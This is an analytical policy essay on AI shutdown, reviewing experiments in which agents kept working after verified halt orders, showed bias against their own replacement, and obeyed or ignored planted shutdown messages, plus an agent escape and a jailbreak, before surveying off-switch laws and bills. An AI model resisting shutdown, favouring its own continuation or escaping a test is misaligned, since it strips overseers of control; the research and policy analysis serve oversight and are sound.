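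These results are evidence against an innate survival drive, at least in these models, but not against Omohundro's argument. His chess robot has no survival drive either, and resists shutdown because it would stop the robot from finishing its job. A reader made this objection under the Google DeepMind post, and one of the researchers replied that the source of the goal still matters. If a model resists only to finish a task it has just been given, a clear instruction can override the task, but a goal it acquired in training might be harder to override.

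An agent that carries on because it misread its instructions can do as much damage as one that is trying to survive, though the two call for different remedies. Other commenters pointed to tests by Anthropic in which most models acted to prevent their own replacement even though nobody had given them an explicit goal. Unclear task instructions can't fully explain that behavior.

A model that complies in all 100 runs of a test could have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. If it complies in all of 1,000 runs, the rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also warn that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

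### Tests on newer models

Palisade's models had advance notice of the shutdown, but in practice an operator is more likely to interrupt an agent in the middle of its work. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, using models that were already fairly old. Each agent was carrying out a routine check on a server when an order to halt arrived. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in the output of their own commands, and when it appeared in the conversation they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs.

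The largest test so far, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), used newer models. It took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off at some point and inserted a shutdown request to see what the model would do next. It tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six versions of the request at ten points in each task, making 63,000 trials in total. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the team had cancelled the task. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

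Most models stopped nearly every time. Overall, models failed to stop 0.8 per cent of the time on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of these. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed 0.9 per cent of the time on the software bugs and 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks, so a developer who had tested it only on the bugs would have badly underestimated how often it fails to stop.

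Some models checked the signature, confirmed that the order was genuine and kept working. In the sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of the failures followed a successful check. The models' output often gave finishing the task as the reason for continuing. According to one request, the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget, its allowance of text, and had to stop immediately. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

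The researchers also tested the models without the signature check. In a separate experiment, they planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that an agent would read during its work. The agent was supposed to ignore these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
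|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that obeys requests without being able to check who sent them is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for its operator, but it also stopped for most of the planted messages. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost all of the planted messages, but it also ignored 23 per cent of the genuine requests. Some suspicion is reasonable when anyone could have written the message, and with the signature check Claude Fable 5 complied every time.

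Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, found a similar trade-off in twelve models. To test whether a user could stop a model, they told it to wait when acting had a higher payoff. To test whether a user could exploit it, they told it to act for a lower payoff. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be stopped without being exploitable.

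*ShutdownMod* measures only how a model responds to a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. It covers only programming work, and it can't show what a model would do in pursuit of a goal acquired in training. The models may also have known they were being tested. Two other AI models, acting as judges, found the tests built from benchmarks easy to recognise, but rated those built from real developers' sessions about as test-like as ordinary use. The failure rate on the tests built from real sessions was still low, which is mildly reassuring.

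Some evidence suggests that models are biased against their own replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models judge a proposed replacement the same way when they are the ones being replaced as when they are not. Most didn't, and the bias was strongest when the new model was only slightly better. The lowest rate of bias was 3.5 per cent, for a version of Claude Sonnet. This bias is a good reason not to ask a model whether its operators should retire it, though a biased opinion is not an attempt to stop a shutdown.

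### What a law can assume

Lawmakers can reasonably assume that most current frontier models will stop when they receive a clear order and can verify its source, so a simple request is a sensible way to deal with everyday faults. A company can also improve compliance with little effort by telling its agents in advance that shutdown takes priority over the task, explaining how to comply, and giving them a way to check the signature on an order.

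Lawmakers can't assume that every agent will obey an order to stop. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, about four of the 1,200 OpenAI agents on the July message board would have kept going, and at Qwen's rate of 11.7 per cent, about 140 would have. Even four could matter, because agents in that incident used access that earlier agents had left behind. The true number could be much higher, since testing agents singly doesn't show what they would do if one of them urged the rest to continue.

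Compliance changed with the task and with the wording and position of the instruction, so a certificate based on one set of prompts wouldn't mean much after a customer had written new ones. A regulator would do better to require tests on the tasks and instructions the company uses, and to require them again whenever the company changes the model or the harness.

Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as resistance. *ShutdownMod* reports that when the signature check was left out, 77 per cent of the failures were silent. The agent continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay. A bill that triggers official action when an AI interferes with shutdown might miss this behaviour, although the effect on a victim would be the same.

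The safest legal duty is therefore one that the company running the agent must meet and that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez observes that a model's resistance is only text until a program carries it out, so the harness can block it. In Munirathinam's tests, a harness that ended the agent's run when the halt order appeared worked in all 120 trials with six models, compared with 23 per cent when the agents had to choose to stop. Those trials used a mock system that gave the agents no way around the harness. OpenAI's agents had obtained administrator accounts, so a company also has to keep its agents away from the controls meant to stop them.

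Full corrigibility is probably too much for a statute to demand. A court can find out whether an agent stopped when ordered to, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that the agent would never deceive its operators or build a successor that ignores them. Lawmakers could still require developers to test for shutdown resistance and publish the failure rates.

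## Laws and bills that require an off switch

Several laws and bills would require companies to have an off switch. Because the duty falls on companies, it doesn't depend on whether a model complies. Some of these measures require a company to be able to stop a product while people are using it, and others cover a model from the start of its training. None had taken effect by December 2026.

| Measure | What must be stoppable | Who can trigger the stop | Earliest stage covered | Status in December 2026 |
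|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A system for a high-risk use | Staff of the company using it | Use | Law since 2024; applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California SB 1047 | A very large model, its training and its derivatives | The developer | Before training | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Large developers' models | The developer, or the state in an emergency | Training | Need a new law |
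| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Very large commercial models | The developer, or the federal government after an incident | Release | In House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models on sale | The developer | Sale | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate |
| Seoul commitments | No running system; companies promise not to build or release models that are too dangerous | The developer | Before training | Voluntary |

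### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This rule is better than a plain duty to cut the power because it mentions a safe state. A company that sells traffic-control software, for example, has to work out what the signals will do after somebody presses the button. The duty applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so the maker of a hiring tool could probably satisfy it with a button that takes the tool out of service and leaves the remaining applications to a recruiter.

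The Act requires the provider to supply the means to stop the system, and the company that uses it to put trained people with the necessary authority in charge. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a stop button for a general-purpose model as such. If a bank builds credit-scoring software on one, only the software needs a button. The Act also exempts research, so the rule doesn't apply to laboratory work. Europe has therefore adopted both parts of Etzioni's proposal, regulating what AI does rather than AI research and requiring an off switch, but without his demand that every AI system have one.

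Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to delay this until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### California's SB 1047 and the veto

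California's SB 1047 regulated AI models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a retrained version of such a model if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

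Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, and stopping the operation of the model and any derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Developers therefore needed an off switch even if they had nothing on sale. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer no longer controlled them.

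The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was running. A training run on rented machines would therefore have had a second off switch, controlled by a different company.

Perhaps the most useful duty in SB 1047 was that developers had to write down in advance their conditions for a full shutdown. A strict written rule would have left OpenAI's on-call staff less room to let the evaluation continue on 27 June 2026. However, the bill let each developer choose its own conditions, so OpenAI might never have written such a rule.

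The bill did not let any official order a shutdown directly. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law and ask a court for an injunction. If the violation had caused deaths, injuries, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

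Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, the bill imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions.

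Newsom used an argument for use-based rules to reject a compulsory off switch, although Etzioni had proposed the two together. The argument is somewhat persuasive against the bill's audits and safety protocols, which would have applied even to a model that only wrote advertisements. It is much less persuasive against the off switch, because a developer needs only one means of halting a model, however many uses its customers find, and a model in training has no deployment setting to consider. Newsom's point about smaller models is stronger.

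SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed a year later, contains no duty to keep an off switch.

### Newsom's order of September 2026

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. His executive order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), but it didn't require any company to install a switch. State officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). They first had to judge whether a compulsory switch was technically feasible and would work (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). Newsom admitted that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to".

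The order went further than SB 1047 on verification. SB 1047 would have had an outside auditor check a developer's compliance once a year. The order required the experts to consider a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation verifies "on an ongoing basis", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Ongoing verification is an improvement because a switch can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, a developer might move a model to new servers and forget to connect some of them to the stop command.

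The verifiers will take time to set up. Newsom had signed the law creating the framework for them, SB 813, only that month. The order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants.

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, and Newsom released it in Washington on 18 November. One of its four outside advisers was Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2024 Science article that called for a ban on building certain planning agents. The report recommends that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. State officials could also order an immediate halt. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain its system.

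UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, to order a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what went wrong.

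The proposed safety standards and independent tests would apply through training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom once criticized a bill for ignoring where a system was deployed, but he now wants rules that apply before deployment. The incidents of 2026 gave him good reason to change his mind.

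The report also addresses the problem that companies usually hire their own auditors, which weakens independent verification. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them. The report suggests that officials could assign the auditors instead. It also proposes that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. The current limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

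None of this has legal force until the legislature acts. Lawmakers could propose bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents the week the report came out. The state is trying to hold a developer liable for past harm, which Etzioni would favour, while asking for powers over development that he would probably resist.

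### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu's website has a draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. Summaries of the introduced bill in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* match the draft's main thresholds, powers and duties, so the sponsors seem to have changed little of substance before introducing it.

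The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If those prices fall, the same sum buys more computing, so increasingly capable models could fall outside the bill unless somebody lowers the threshold. The company must also operate the system or a product that includes it, offer it to outsiders through an online service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use.

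Read literally, the revenue test would exempt the newest models, because a model released this year had no revenue last year. Lieu and Moran presumably meant to count a developer's revenue from all its large models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could clarify this, since the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require each covered company to be able to do four things:

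1. Stop the system's inference.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The draft doesn't explain how the fourth capability differs from the first. The third covers suspected breaches of the law or of the company's terms of service, as well as more serious incidents. None of the four mentions training, which SB 1047 named.

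When writing the rules, the Secretary has to consider whether a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary also has to consider milder steps, such as throttling a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its customers to an earlier version. The voluntary standards for shutting down a system aren't due until 180 days after the bill becomes law, so companies might have to obey binding rules before they see the government's advice on how to do so.

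The draft doesn't require companies to test the switch. It requires an audit only after a company has carried out an emergency order, whereas California wants independent checks before an emergency. The draft also doesn't count technical defects as violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them, so a company whose switch failed when the government needed it could arguably avoid a fine by repairing it in time.

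A company would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

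Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. That seems right for an early-warning system, but developers may disagree about what counts as hiding an intention.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can determine that a covered incident has occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company carries out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. It must also notify users where practicable and preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators may need later.

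The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The draft sets no expiry date for an order, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

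Fines run to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a developer at the bill's revenue threshold, the larger fine would use up a year's covered income in 25 days. But a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours, so it might pay the fine for a while rather than halt its main product. The government could still ask a court to intervene.

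### The bill and the attack on Hugging Face

Rep. Ted Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face. That is doubtful, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The draft is dated the last day of the attack, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of an agent that escapes from a test. Broadband Breakfast quotes the same exclusion from the bill that Lieu and Moran introduced two days after the disclosure.

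Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but OpenAI would probably have the stronger case. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Homeland Security could say that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define, and the evaluation was still running during the attack.

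The bill's limit to systems offered to third parties is a second obstacle, since most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. This obstacle is less certain than the testing exclusion because the limit is part of the draft's definition of a covered company, and OpenAI sells other large models. A regulator could argue that a company covered because of its products must also keep an off switch for its unreleased models. OpenAI could reply that "such technology" in the text means the particular system in question.

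Without the testing exclusion, the attack would probably have counted as a loss of control under the bill, because the agents had departed from their assigned tasks. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects a computer outside the test.

Even so, the bill would have done little to stop this attack, because OpenAI could already halt its agents but didn't know it needed to. Lieu's office also cites the federal government's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026, but that example fits no better, because the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident, and having dangerous capabilities doesn't count as one.

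In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, said officials were very unlikely to be able to use such a bill to deal with cyber intrusions. He also feared "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and do no more. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047. This worry seems minor if the rules require something as basic as being able to stop inference, but more serious if they prescribe a particular design that soon becomes outdated.

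Reason also blames years of approvals and paperwork for holding back commercial drones in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor used drones to argue that clear rules can help an industry grow. Both could be right, because clear rules can help an industry even if waiting for approvals slows it down. H.R. 9917 doesn't require approval before a release, so Reason's complaint about delay applies to it only weakly.

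The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, with 12 co-sponsors, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it lapses in January, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him chairman of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters may support an off switch without knowing what it would turn off, so the poll is weak evidence of support for this bill.

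### The AI Emergency Button Act

A simpler bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require an off switch for any advanced AI model on sale in the United States. Companies would decide when to use it, whereas H.R. 9917 also lets the government order its use. Representative Thomas Kean Jr. has a House version of Kennedy's bill.

Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was too broad for a technology Congress didn't yet understand. He said it might affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused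 because another study could mean further delay.

Paul's objection is a good one against Etzioni's demand for an off switch on any AI. If a program only checks prescriptions and displays warnings, a doctor can already stop it by closing the window. The objection is weaker against a bill that covers only advanced models. Such a bill could still affect a hospital whose prescription checker ran on one of those models, because the checker would fail when the developer switched the model off. The hospital would have no legal duty to install a switch, but it would need a plan for working without the software.

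European law partly answers Paul's question. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the maker of a prescription checker might well have to supply a stop button if the software counts as a high-risk medical device. The doctor wouldn't have this duty, and the proportionality requirement should keep it modest.

Like H.R. 9917, Kennedy's bill would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It would be more useful against a developer that had never built a way to halt its model.

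Paul's objection doesn't show how the whole Senate would vote. Unless Congress acts before it adjourns, this bill will also lapse in early January.

### The British refusal and the Seoul commitments

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026). Hale's title, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from a remark that superintelligent systems "created in the US" would overrun a country anyway. This is essentially Etzioni's point about rivals, applied to a smaller country.

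If only Britain banned training, American laboratories would carry on, which is a strong objection to such a ban but a weaker one to an off switch. Britain could require any company that sells a model there to show that it can cut off British customers, and could demand a working switch for models that run in British data centres. Making an American company halt a model on American computers would be much harder, so a British switch would offer only partial protection.

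Britain had earlier preferred a voluntary approach. In May 2024 it and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish how they would stay below them. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The agreement doesn't require a company to have any means of halting a running system, though some news reports described it as a kill switch.

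The promise covers development, so on paper it covers more than H.R. 9917. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and nobody can fine a company that breaks the promise. A company could also keep the promise in good faith and still have no reliable way to halt a model it had already released.

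## Who may order a shutdown, and what a wrong one costs

Etzioni called for an off switch in his op-ed but didn't say who should decide when to use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had no control over Anthropic's servers, but it claimed the authority to make the company stop two of its models. In response to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic took them offline worldwide within hours.

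| Who decides | What they can halt | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Models it runs itself | Knows the system and can act in minutes | Loses revenue by stopping |
| Customer | Its own use of a model | Knows what work depends on the model | Can't protect anyone else |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | Can compare several developers' systems | Needs expert staff and access to evidence |
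| Court | Whatever a party asks it to stop | Independent, and can hear both sides | Usually waits for somebody to sue |
| Minister | Whatever the law allows | Can act within hours | May act for political reasons |

Several parties can hold the authority to order a shutdown at once. A hospital should be able to stop using a diagnostic tool without asking anyone's permission. The hard cases are those where one person's decision halts a model for everyone else.

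### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026,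 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US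 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but that included those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough, because the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, so Anthropic would have needed to check its customers' employees too. It therefore cut off everyone's access to both models, while its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

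Allies lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the suspension also led to calls for "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign technology. The law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models as well. But a European company that relied on Fable 5 still lost it, and now knows that Washington can cut off its access.

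Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials.

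The suspension may have prevented very little. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

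The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when foreign military intelligence might obtain an item. That regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

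It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, because the customer never receives the weights. Sending the weights abroad would be a much clearer case. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

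Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every conversation with a model an export.

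Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order. By then the models had been offline for 11 days, so a court seems better suited to reviewing an emergency order than to issuing one.

The government hasn't given up the power. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

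### Objections to government authority

Political misuse is the most serious worry, and the June order shows why. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court when the order came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. CEPA, a think tank, objects that officials reviewed and cleared the model before launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from a company.

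None of this proves retaliation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though a request is much milder than an order backed by criminal penalties. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the department's evaluation of the risks. But he confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. The procedure gave outsiders no way to tell whether the officials acted in good faith.

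Adam Thierer, who is concerned about free speech, told Reason that a mandatory off switch for any information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". In 2010 a proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch" failed partly because of this concern. A minister who didn't have to give reasons could halt a chatbot because its answers embarrassed the government. A law could reduce this risk by allowing halts only for specified physical or security harms, and never for the opinions in a model's output.

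Such a law would also have to say how serious the danger must be. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a halt, what the halt would shut off and when it would be justified. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government may now halt a model every time someone finds a vulnerability. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If that is right, the power to halt models with known jailbreaks would in practice cover every model.

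Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. These are sensible criteria for a law to build on, provided AI companies don't do the scoring alone.

Thierer's worry that companies would do only the minimum applies less to an emergency power, since the June order led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. A greater danger may be that a company concludes from the Amazon report that it could lose a product by letting others look for flaws. It might then give outside researchers less access, and flaws would stay hidden longer.

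### Objections to leaving it with the developer

A developer that halts its own product loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The accusation may be unfair if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, but Anthropic had a conflict of interest. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

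The developer may also learn of the danger late. OpenAI took 11 days to trace the July 2026 escape to its own agents. A government official would probably have learned even later, so the delay is mainly a reason to require developers and victims to report incidents quickly. A regulator that received reports from several victims might connect them before the developer did.

Days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. His co-founder Jack Clark later said that off switches may need to be mandatory, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). In the same article, the security researcher Gary McGraw dismisses Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, comparing it to asking cult members to report on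 their own cult. He would rather make companies disclose how they build and test their models.

The developer should usually act first, because it can halt a model fastest and with the least collateral damage. The government needs a reserve power for cases in which the developer refuses or doesn't respond.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Whoever has the authority will have to use it before the facts are certain. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless halt, and L the harm that a halt would prevent if the danger is real, minus the cost of the disruption. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Halting is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

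**p > C / (C + L)**

Suppose C is $50 million and L is $950 million. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the cost of the June suspension. The threshold is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. If an official faces 20 cases at that probability and halts the system each time, about 19 of the halts will be needless. Those will cost $950 million in total, which equals the harm prevented by the one justified halt. Above 5 per cent, halting is better on average, even though most halts may still be needless.

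A needless halt is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. Even if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the June order could have been reasonable given what officials knew. But they would have needed reason to think a halt would prevent a lot of harm, and the availability of similar models makes that less likely.

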